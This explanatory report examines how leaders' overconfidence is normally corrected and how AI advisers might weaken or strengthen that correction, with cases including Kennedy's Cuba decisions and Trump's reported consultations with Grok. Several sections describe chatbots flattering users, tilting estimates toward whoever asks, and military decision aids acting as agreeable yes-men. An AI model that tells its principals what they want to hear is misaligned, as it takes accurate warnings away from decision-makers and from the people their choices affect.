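An AI adviser could be franker in some respects than an official would dare to be. It has no promotion to lose by mentioning the neighbour's defence treaty, no family for a dictator to threaten, and no need to predict which side will win a struggle for power.

But training for approval can push a chatbot's answers in the same direction as an ambitious aide's. A person who rates an answer without being able to check it is in much the same position as Prendergast's manager, and may reward the answer for matching what they already believe. The minister can promise a nervous aide that his job is safe whatever he tells her, but the same promise wouldn't undo a chatbot's training.

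## What normally corrects an overconfident leader?

If a minister closes a strait expecting a neighbouring country to back down, and warships arrive instead, she will learn that she was wrong, whatever her staff told her. Other checks can work before the damage is done: advisers who know something she doesn't, an obligation to explain her decision, people whose job is to argue against her plan, and institutions she doesn't control. Each of these sometimes fails, and some can make a leader more confident in a mistaken judgment.

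### Learning from outcomes

A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow will soon know whether it rained, and can make another forecast the next day. Suppose it rains on only six of ten such days. That record is about 22 times as likely if her 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time as if they come true 90% of the time, so she has good reason to lower her confidence. The minister's record was also six out of ten, but it took her two years to collect.

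Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that experience produces skill only when a person's surroundings contain reliable signs of what is going to happen and the person can learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighters can learn to tell when a building is about to collapse. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, because they get less practice with hail. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent his career studying experts' successes and Kahneman their mistakes.

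Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 15 years studying experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because history is too complex to predict far ahead. The minister's question about next week may be easier, so Tetlock's result doesn't show that her judgement is worthless.

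Political outcomes are also hard to interpret. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list several reasons, most of which could apply in the strait. If the neighbour backs down after three weeks, the minister can say that she was right except about the timing. If a change of government there ends the standoff, she may take credit for luck. And if she never closes the strait, she won't find out what closing it would have done.

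Feedback can even reinforce a mistaken belief. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true. A minister who is convinced that a neighbouring country is hostile might send warships, see the country arm itself in response, and conclude that she was right.

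War is partly predictable. Kahneman and Klein compare it to poker, where good moves reliably improve a player's chances without guaranteeing a win. But people can be expert in one part of a job and not in another. An admiral who knows his ships may feel just as confident predicting when a foreign cabinet will give in, even though he has seen that happen only twice.

### Advisers who know different things

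Advisers can correct a leader before events do, provided they tell each other what they know. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 135 three-person groups that had to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member received only part of the information, which made the best candidate look worse than the others. These groups could identify the best candidate only by pooling their information.

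Groups of three had to choose the best of four candidates. Only 7% of groups chose correctly when all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate. That rose to 26% when members disagreed but all favoured wrong candidates, and to 62% when they disagreed and one of them favoured the right candidate. Disagreement made people talk for longer and share more of what they knew. But 26% is about what groups would achieve by choosing at random, so disagreement is much more useful when someone in the group is right.

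Experienced people may do no better. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar exercise in which 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations considered three candidates. Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate. In 16 groups, exactly one member had favoured that candidate at the start, and only two of those groups came to agree with that member. The time limit may partly explain these results, since the board members had at most 15 minutes, whereas the groups that disagreed in the earlier experiment talked for about 26 minutes on average.

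The board members were fairly confident that they had chosen well, and the groups that were right were no more confident than the groups that were wrong. Groups in which most members had agreed from the start were more confident. A minister could therefore leave a meeting reassured by a consensus that existed before anyone spoke, without having heard from the one official who remembers the third dispute.

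### Having to justify a decision in advance

Expecting to defend a decision can make people look for its weaknesses. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when this pressure reduces bias, has no effect or makes matters worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when it begins before people decide, they respect the audience but don't know its views, and they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

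An experiment shows why these conditions matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their answers to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose politics they didn't know.

People who knew the listener's politics shifted their own views towards the listener's, while those who didn't know considered more sides of each issue, as if preparing for objections from any direction. This happened when people wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. But when they took a position first, they spent most of their effort defending it.

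Some evidence suggests that accountability also improves calibration. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and had more realistic confidence. But in the paper's own experiment, with 160 students, participants who had to justify their predictions paid more attention to all the information, including irrelevant details, such as how often a student played tennis when the task was to predict his grades.

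An audience's views may also be hard to hide. In *An Examination of the Effects of Accountability when Auditors are Uncertain*, auditors who were accountable to their superiors gave answers closer to what they thought those superiors would say. Accountability had no significant effect on how they processed the information. A minister usually has a good idea of what her cabinet thinks, particularly if the prime minister chose its members for their loyalty.

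Scrutiny can make overconfidence worse if it comes after a leader has publicly committed to a policy. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they faced a sceptical board. If the cabinet questions the minister before she announces the closure, she may discover a flaw in her plan, but the same questions after she has announced it on television may make her more determined to prove that she was right.

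### Organised challenge

If nobody objects to a plan, a leader can appoint someone to argue against it. The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The job gives an official an excuse to say things that might otherwise damage his career. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* that past research found groups performed better with a devil's advocate than with expert-based methods that involved no conflict.

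Sincere opponents seem to work even better. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people discussed by computer how much compensation to award an injured person. Everyone initially favoured a low award. One member then argued for a high award, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, using the same arguments in both cases. People who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting their original position.

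The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it would help if the devil's advocate really believed the argument and everybody knew it. It didn't help, and only unassigned dissent led people to think of more solutions to a management problem. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role, partly because they can't persuade that person to change his mind.

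These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, so they don't show that sincere dissent produced more accurate decisions. But Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, also found the pattern among 201 employees and managers. Groups with real disagreements were less inclined to look only for supporting information, and appointing a devil's advocate helped less. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which fits the minister's behaviour when she stopped calling people who might disagree with her. The study doesn't show what would happen if the confidence came from a chatbot.

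The political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a system that relies less on acting. People from different parts of a government argue for different options in a structured, balanced debate. The foreign ministry might argue for arbitration and the navy for escorts, each with its own information and some real belief in its case. The leader listens without revealing a preference. Tetlock singled out the idea as promising in his 1985 paper *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*. Multiple advocacy can fail if one department has far more staff or better access to the leader, or if all the departments rely on the same faulty report.

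Coffeng and colleagues tried a simpler version in which board members drew cards to decide which candidate each should represent. Other groups listed each candidate's strengths and weaknesses on a sheet. Three of the 21 groups that used one of these methods chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. There were too few groups to show that the methods did harm, but people who used the methods felt that they had weighed the pros and cons better. A debate that changed nothing could falsely reassure a leader in the same way.

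A red team goes further than a devil's advocate by trying to defeat the plan, often by playing the enemy. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, a red team under the retired general Paul Van Riper used missiles and small boats to "sink" 16 ships early on. The organisers restored the fleet and restricted what the red team could do next because they wanted to test other parts of the plan. Even so, the episode shows how easily the people who commission a challenge can set its result aside.

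### Checks from outside

The minister can ignore a red team because it works for her government, but legislatures and courts can stop her even if she remains convinced she is right. In August 2013, the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a motion supporting military action in Syria in principle, and the prime minister, David Cameron, abandoned the idea. In 1952, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and he returned them.

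Neither case shows that the leader's judgement was wrong. The court ruled on Truman's powers, and a court might find a disastrous blockade legal. Legislators vote on whether a plan is wise, but they may depend on the government for their information, and those in the leader's party may have careers to protect.

Company boards can question a chief executive before a deal and dismiss one after a failure. But many directors see mainly what management shows them. Most participants in Coffeng and colleagues' experiment sat on supervisory boards, whose duties include monitoring managers, and their groups still pooled information badly.

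Markets can act faster. In September 2022, the British government under Liz Truss announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from its independent budget watchdog. Within days, the pound fell to a record low against the dollar and the government's borrowing costs jumped. Truss reversed most of the cuts and announced her resignation within a month. But investors can react only to what they know, and a minister will try to keep a naval operation secret until it starts.

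Journalists can break that secrecy, although editors may hold back a story if officials say publishing it would endanger lives. Elections are harder to avoid but usually come too late to stop a particular decision. Voters also judge a government on many things at once, so a minister who loses her seat may blame the economy.

Making advisers more independent doesn't always improve their advice. Tetlock and Mellers warn that intelligence analysts who depend entirely on politicians' approval may become sycophants, while those who answer only to each other may stop addressing the questions politicians need answered. An adviser needs enough independence to disagree with the minister, but also enough contact with her to know what she is about to decide.

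### Kennedy and Cuba

The best-known comparison of a bad advisory process with a better one comes from President John F. Kennedy's two crises over Cuba. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Kennedy had inherited the plan from President Eisenhower and approved it. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days.

The CIA officers who planned the Bay of Pigs landing also advised Kennedy on its chances. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff gave an early version of the plan a "fair chance", and the officer who wrote those words later said he meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger objected in writing but said little in the main meetings. Senator William Fulbright objected in front of Kennedy, who went ahead anyway.

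Some important information was scattered, as it was in the experiments with job candidates. Kennedy believed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape into the mountains. But the planners had moved the landing site, and anyone with a map could have told him that about 80 miles of difficult country, much of it swamp, now lay between the site and the mountains. *The New York Times* also toned down a report on the coming invasion, and Kennedy reportedly told one of its editors later that printing more might have saved him from a colossal mistake.

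In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike. He kept the discovery secret for six days while a group of officials and experienced outsiders argued over a strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. They split into smaller groups to write plans and criticise each other's, and Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. He chose the blockade. On 28 October, the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles, after the United States had secretly promised to withdraw its own from Turkey.

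The psychologist Irving Janis made the contrast famous in 1972. He blamed the first decision largely on groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree overrides its judgement, and credited the second to better procedures. But Roderick Kramer, who re-examined the Bay of Pigs in 1998, put more weight on Kennedy's political calculations, since cancelling a plan that Eisenhower had started would have made the new president look weak.

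Kennedy also secretly recorded many of the meetings in 1962. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, used the tapes to show that the president's brother Robert had been more aggressive than his memoir suggested. The advisory process may have steered the president away from an air strike in the first week, but on 27 October he argued for trading the missiles in Turkey over the objections of most of his advisers.

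Luck also played a part. Kennedy didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. If they had, the same week of open debate might have ended in nuclear war. Two cases with the same president can illustrate how advice works, but they can't show that the new procedures caused the better result.

### What makes a correction work

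One warning during the missile crisis met all the conditions for correcting a leader. On 21 October, the day before Kennedy announced the blockade, military commanders told him in person that an air strike would destroy at most about 90% of the known missiles. The commanders didn't oppose using force, so he couldn't dismiss their warning as timid. He also hadn't yet committed himself in public. He could hardly ignore the warning, because a surviving missile might destroy an American city.

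A working correction must therefore be independent, reach the leader, arrive in time and be costly to ignore. The warnings before the Bay of Pigs each lacked at least one of these:

| Requirement | Bay of Pigs | Air strike warning, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The planners judged their own plan | The commanders' estimate counted against their own option |
| Reaches the leader | The phrase "fair chance" hid the officer's real estimate | They told Kennedy in person |
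| Arrives in time | The defeat made the flaws plain only after the landing | They spoke before he announced his decision |
| Costly to ignore | Kennedy could overrule Fulbright at little immediate cost | A surviving missile might destroy a city |

Advisers' independence matters even when nobody is trying to please the leader. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbour will back down, and five advisers who are each right 70% of the time all tell her that it will. She should be about 99% confident if they reached that view separately, but only 70% confident if they all got it from the same intelligence report, even though she hears five people agree in both cases.

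War often fails on all four counts. Intelligence services, the navy and friendly governments may all rely on one source inside the neighbour's cabinet. Secrecy keeps the plan from legislators and reporters who might find flaws in it, and confines bad news to a few offices. The neighbour's real intentions may become clear only when its ships open fire. Even then, the minister may find it easier to send more ships than to admit a mistake, because the sailors will suffer for her error before she does.

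Grand strategy, a country's long-term plan for its security, can be even harder to correct. If the minister decides that her country should confront its neighbour for a generation, the results may take twenty years to appear. Her successors will argue about whether the policy failed or somebody abandoned it too soon.

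## How could AI advisers weaken those corrections?

To change a leader's mind, a warning has to be independent, reach her, arrive in time and have consequences for her if she ignores it. AI advisers could interfere with each of these requirements, or help with some of them. Researchers have measured a few of these effects directly. Others are inferred from measured effects, but nobody has tested them on leaders. The rest are speculative.

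### Replacing people who might object

When the minister consulted a chatbot instead of the chiefs of staff, she got an answer within seconds and avoided a leak. But nobody else knew about her plan, so nobody could object to it later. If she had asked the retired admiral about closing the strait, he could have thought it over and rung her two days afterwards with an objection.

Researchers have measured part of this effect. They found that executives who used ChatGPT forecast a share price less accurately than executives who talked to peers. But the researchers assigned the executives to these groups, so the result doesn't show that leaders would choose to stop consulting people. The claim that they would is an inference. It gets some support from the finding that people who used sycophantic AI came to find human company more effortful, and from Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'*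 (2026), which reports that President Trump's close advisers were alarmed by how much weight he gave Grok.

An accurate AI could also displace people. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which good personal advice can reduce people's own efforts to learn so much that the general knowledge they share eventually disappears. A ministry with a reliable chatbot might similarly stop paying for a specialist who reads the neighbour's newspapers and knows its officials. The minister would then have nobody to tell her when the chatbot was wrong.

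### Borrowed authority

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI could give leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". The minister's hunch is an example of this.

In *The AI Lawyer Trap*, the chief executive Glenn Sanford (2025) describes an informal test of this. He gave an AI an imaginary legal dispute and asked for advice as the head of the company that was suing. The AI put that company's chance of winning at 65%. When he asked again as the head of the company being sued, it put the suing company's chance at 25%. This was a single test, and an AI's answers can vary randomly. But if an executive took the 65% figure to a board meeting, the directors couldn't tell that it depended on who had asked.

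Colleagues might give such a number too much weight. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that decision-makers will defer more readily to AI if they mistake its output for reasoned, truth-seeking judgement. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, Wharton researchers found that people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

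Other evidence suggests that people are more cautious. Participants in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which experts considered an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could recommend military action, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Yet one expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there.

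The wording of a question can change an AI's answer, and people sometimes defer to that answer, but the combined effect on a cabinet is only an inference. The danger is probably greatest when a briefing doesn't mention that a chatbot helped write it, because readers then have no reason to ask how someone worded the question.

### Ready rebuttals

The minister also asked the chatbot how to answer the foreign ministry's objections. An official might spend a week working out that the neighbour's ally would probably intervene, and the chatbot could give the minister a neat reply to that in seconds.

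Replies that a chatbot prepares for a leader could greatly reduce the effect of good objections. Suppose she is 90% confident that she is right and hears three independent objections, each strong enough to divide her odds by 3. Her odds should fall from 9 to 1/3, or 25% confidence. If she divides by only 1.2 each time because she has a prepared reply, she will still be 84% confident. That would be reasonable if the replies were sound, but a sycophantic chatbot may produce an equally neat reply to a correct objection.

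Preparing for a meeting can also improve her judgement, because she has to read the objections before she can answer them. But the research on accountability suggests this is more likely to help if she does it before taking a position.

The effect of AI rebuttals on real meetings is speculative, and the rebuttals may not silence anyone. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, provoked an outcry when he cited Google's Gemini against his critics, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

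### Speed

Slow preparation leaves more time for warnings to reach a leader. If a serious warning has a 20% chance of reaching the minister each day, and the closure takes six days to prepare, she has a 74% chance of receiving at least one before she acts. If AI lets her staff finish in a day, the chance falls to 20%.

Faster decisions also let a commander repeat a mistake more often before discovering it. If a headquarters needs ten days to find out whether a strike hit the right target, a commander who approves five strikes a day will have approved 50 before learning the result of the first, and one who approves fifty a day will have approved 500. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that the pressure to find targets grows during any conflict because the military exhausts its existing list after about two weeks.

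But AI may not speed up every decision. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect it could slow a crisis down, because officials would have to check the extra information it produced and work out whether an AI was behind the adversary's moves. The effect on heads of government is therefore speculative.

### Agreeable AI in the military

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) applies the worry about sycophancy to AI that helps armed forces choose targets and plan operations. The Asser Institute (2025), where Kwik works, gives the example of an officer who hears from an AI that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

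Kwik theorises that a sycophantic AI would worsen commanders' existing biases in the short term and lead their organisations to trust it too much in the long term. The short-term effect is plausible because experiments on civilians have found that validation can make people more certain. The long-term effect is speculative, but it could arise from the AI's track record. If officers are right nine times in ten about whether a target is clear, an AI that always agrees with them will also be right nine times in ten, so its record will look good even though it has added nothing. Headquarters might then skip a slower check, such as a second drone flight, whenever the officer and the AI agree, and lose the chance to catch the errors they share.

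Existing rules may not prevent this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover AI that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to a human commander.

Commanders have strong reasons to want accurate answers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks the public often underestimates how cautiously the US military approaches new technology. She notes that commanders want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and misidentified targets. But that caution helps only if they realise that the AI's agreement may be influenced by their own opinion.

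### Excuses

If the closure fails, the minister could blame the AI. Erskine and Miller warn that people may imagine that an AI can bear responsibility for a decision, which lets leaders "off the moral hook". The minister might then replace the software and keep trusting her own judgement, even though closing the strait was her idea. She could also ask the chatbot what went wrong, and a sycophantic chatbot might tell her that only the timing was wrong.

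This channel is speculative, and AI could also make excuses harder to sustain. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that if the US president had a purpose-built AI adviser, some of the president's questions and the AI's answers might count as official records, and Congress could make funding conditional on preserving them. Unlike a corridor chat with an aide, which leaves no record, a log of the minister's conversations with the AI would show who first suggested the closure and whether she had asked about the neighbour's allies.

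### Data from a frightened public

Autocrats struggle to find out what people think because criticising them is dangerous. Machine learning can estimate public opinion from people's behaviour without the political risks of an election or an open debate. But Farrell and colleagues argue, in a passage quoted by MediaPost, that AI can harm autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

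Imagine a country where 40% of people oppose the ruler, but three in four of those opponents are too frightened to show it. An AI that learns from what people say and post will detect only 10% opposition. A million more posts will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 40%. If the ruler then arrests some of the visible opponents, others will go quiet, and the next estimate will be even lower. He may conclude that the arrests have won people over.

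According to Farrell and colleagues, biased data is a more visible problem in democracies, so citizens can reduce it through other kinds of feedback. An autocrat has fewer ways to discover the bias.

Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* describes a study of how propaganda gets into chatbots through the text used to train them. In that text, documents from Chinese state media were more than ten times as common as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Chatbots, including the American models ChatGPT and Claude, tended to give answers that favoured the Chinese government, especially to questions in Chinese. An official in Beijing who consulted a foreign chatbot for an outside opinion might therefore get some of his own government's propaganda back. The study did not test officials, so the claim that this would lead to worse decisions is an inference.

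Better data wouldn't solve everything. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains that any system that predicts threats needs a threshold for raising the alarm. With a low threshold, the regime represses harmless people and creates a backlash, while with a high one it misses real threats.

A similar distortion could happen inside a democratic ministry. If officials slant their reports towards what the minister expects, a chatbot that summarises those reports will repeat the slant. The minister might mistake the summary for an independent check on her officials.

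### When everyone consults the same models

Suppose five advisers each estimate how many days the neighbour could sustain a standoff, and each is typically wrong by about 10 days. Averaging their answers helps because some guess too high and others too low. It helps less if they all consult the same AI and make the same mistake.

The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of advisers is how many fully independent advisers would be as accurate, on average, as the group. To find it:

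1. Let v be the variance of one adviser's error, meaning the average of its square (assuming the errors average zero).
2. The average of n advisers' estimates has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.
3. The average of m independent advisers' estimates has an error variance of v ÷ m.
4. Setting these equal gives m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

With five advisers and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Adding more advisers barely helps when the correlation is high:

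| Correlation of errors | Effective number, out of 5 advisers | Effective number, out of 50 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the minister averaged the answers of five independent advisers, her typical error would be about 4.5 days. If the advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 9.2 days, hardly better than asking one person. If she still thought the advisers were independent, she would also be overprecise. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, the range she believed had a 90% chance of containing the answer would contain it only about 58% of the time.

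#### How similar are the models' mistakes?

The true correlation between the errors of a leader's advisers is unknown, but researchers have measured how similar the models' own errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

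Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, so five such advisers would provide only about as much information as 1.4 advisers whose errors were independent. The true correlation is probably lower, because the researchers measured errors against their own ratings, and any mistake in those ratings would make all the models look wrong in the same direction.

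A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but that is little help to someone who doesn't know which model to believe.

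Shared errors could also weaken a company board's oversight. If a chief executive drafts a merger plan with one model and the directors check it with another, the second model may miss the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models to grade each other. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

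But models don't agree about everything. For *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same detailed checklist for analysing policies. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several goals. In one American rule on access to AI, the two models identified cybersecurity and auditing requirements that Grok largely overlooked. Consulting different models can therefore reveal something that one of them missed, even if their errors often overlap.

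#### Can shared AI still be worth using?

An AI that makes advisers' errors more similar can still improve the group's judgement if it makes each adviser accurate enough. Suppose the minister's five advisers start with typical errors of 10 days and a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they read the same intelligence reports. Their average has a typical error of 6.6 days. If using the same AI raises the correlation to 0.8, each adviser's typical error must fall to about 7.2 days to keep the group as accurate as before. If each adviser's error falls to 6 days, the group's falls to 5.5.

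The balance may also change over time, as AI-influenced opinions become training data for the next version of the AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person starts with one piece of private information. People repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of their contacts and the output of an AI, which learns from everyone's current beliefs. If the AI updates too quickly, it soon learns from beliefs it has already influenced, and no fixed way of weighting people's beliefs then reliably improves what they learn across different social networks.

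In the model, separate systems improve learning when each one learns from people who know its topic. Replacing them with one general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. By analogy, the minister might do better with separate tools for naval logistics and foreign politics. But people in the model get no new information from the world after the start, while a ministry gets new reports every day.

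#### Rivals with the same adviser

The neighbour's defence minister might consult the same chatbot about how to break the closure. In Sanford's test, the AI gave one side a 65% chance of winning when he asked on its behalf, and implied a 75% chance for the other side when he asked as that side's head. These add up to 140%, when they should add up to 100%. If this happened in the strait, both ministers would expect to win. That is speculative, since nobody has shown that AI advice made two real governments overconfident about the same dispute.

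### How AI could strengthen correction

An AI has no career to protect, and people may listen when it disagrees with them, as they did in Kovach and colleagues' experiment on guessing ages.

An AI can also criticise a leader in private. If an admiral contradicts a minister in front of the cabinet, the minister may defend her plan to avoid losing face. If she reads a chatbot's objections alone, she can drop the plan before anyone knows she had it. This benefit is an inference from research on accountability, in which public commitment made people more defensive. But private criticism is easy to ignore, because nobody else knows she received it.

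DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned because of what an AI told them. Their answers are weak evidence of what they would actually do, and abandoning a good plan because of bad AI advice would be dangerous. Still, the figure suggests that many executives don't see AI only as a source of support.

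Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest using AI to challenge leaders' assumptions, attack their preferred strategy and check that they have considered all the main options. This could be particularly useful in a crisis, when people tend to fix on the first option they hear. But in the experiments on devil's advocates, assigned critics had less effect than people who sincerely disagreed. It is unclear whether people would discount an AI that someone had told to criticise them.

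#### Getting past intermediaries

Bad news often has to pass through several officials before it reaches a leader. If four officials each have an 80% chance of passing on an unwelcome report, it will reach the leader only 41% of the time. An AI that reads the original report could tell the leader directly. DiNapoli imagines a presidential adviser made up of several AI agents, perhaps including one that acts as a red team, with access to classified and unclassified information.

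China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*. So software can find information that local officials would rather hide. But local governments began to abandon the system in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Intermediaries who can't stop an AI from reporting bad news may still be able to get the AI removed.

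An AI also can't recover information that nobody collected. DiNapoli notes that during the Cuban missile crisis the CIA vastly underestimated how many Soviet troops were in Cuba. An AI that relied on the CIA's figures would have given Kennedy the same mistaken impression, unless it had found evidence that contradicted them.

#### Helping leaders with small staffs

AI could help most where a leader has few people to ask. A large country's foreign ministry may have a team working on a neighbouring country, while a small country's may have one person who covers that neighbour and six other countries. The founder of a small company may have nobody who understands foreign tax law. A chatbot may point such leaders to a treaty or regulation that their staff would have missed.

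Some evidence supports this benefit. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors on objective tasks among people who would otherwise have decided alone.

### What would decide which effect is stronger

The effect of AI advisers depends largely on whether they add to the warnings a leader hears or replace them. Suppose that when the minister makes a bad plan, people have a 50% chance of changing her mind, and an AI independently has a 30% chance. If she listens to both, the chance that she is corrected rises to 65%. But if she consults people so much less that their chance falls to 20%, the total is 44%, lower than the 50% without AI. The total stays at or above 50% only if people still have at least about a 29% chance of changing her mind.

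These numbers apply only if the AI can notice mistakes that the staff miss. If it warns her only about problems her staff would have caught anyway, it adds nothing, and any reduction in human advice makes her worse off. She also needs to consult it before committing herself, and to ask a question that doesn't reveal the answer she wants.

A leader may not notice which effect AI is having on her. The linguist Dan Jurafsky says in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more dogmatic.

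A crisis exercise could measure these effects. The organisers could give an AI adviser to some randomly chosen teams of officers or executives, and hide a decisive warning in a junior official's report. They could record whether each leader spoke to the official, saw the warning and changed the plan. Repeating the exercise with the same teams over several months would show whether leaders who at first consulted both people and AI gradually stopped consulting the people.

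## What is known about leaders who have consulted AI?

Presidents and executives already consult AI, but the public cases from 2025 and 2026 show only a few parts of the feedback loop and involve a lot of guesswork.

### Trump, Grok and the capture of Maduro

In December 2025, President Trump reportedly spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy while Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the chatbot, was visiting him at the White House. Cortellessa (2026) broke the story in *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME profile of Trump. The story came from an official who was at the meeting, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI* (2026). The official said that Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many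 Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat* notes that nothing in TIME's account indicates that Grok recommended capturing him.

American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and Venezuelans celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump concluded that Grok was ingenious.

Grok's prediction that "many" Venezuelans would celebrate was easy to get right. Venezuela has about 28 million people, so the prediction would have been correct even if only one in twenty, or 1.4 million people, had celebrated. A competent regional specialist would probably have given the same answer. Grok's success is weak evidence that it could answer a harder question, such as who would govern the country afterwards.

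Whether the answer was also sycophantic depends on whether Grok would have predicted angry crowds for someone who sounded opposed to the operation.

Trump was also leaning towards force before he asked Grok. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026) notes that he publicly confirmed on 15 October 2025, weeks before the meeting, that he had authorised covert CIA operations in Venezuela. He wouldn't say whether their aim was to overthrow Maduro, but he had raised the possibility of strikes on land. Grok may still have made him more willing to order the raid. Raw Story reported that his close advisers were alarmed by how much weight he gave Grok, which would be consistent with that. But the public doesn't know how likely he was to order the raid before the conversation, how he worded his question, or whether he listened less to other people afterwards.

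In a letter dated 28 October 2026, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked Trump whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. They argued that the law on presidential records requires him to keep his prompts and the answers, and they requested a briefing by 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* reports that a White House official told POLITICO that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". That leaves open whether the White House considers the Grok session a required record. It may not have a record of the session at all, since a conversation on somebody else's account might leave nothing on government systems.

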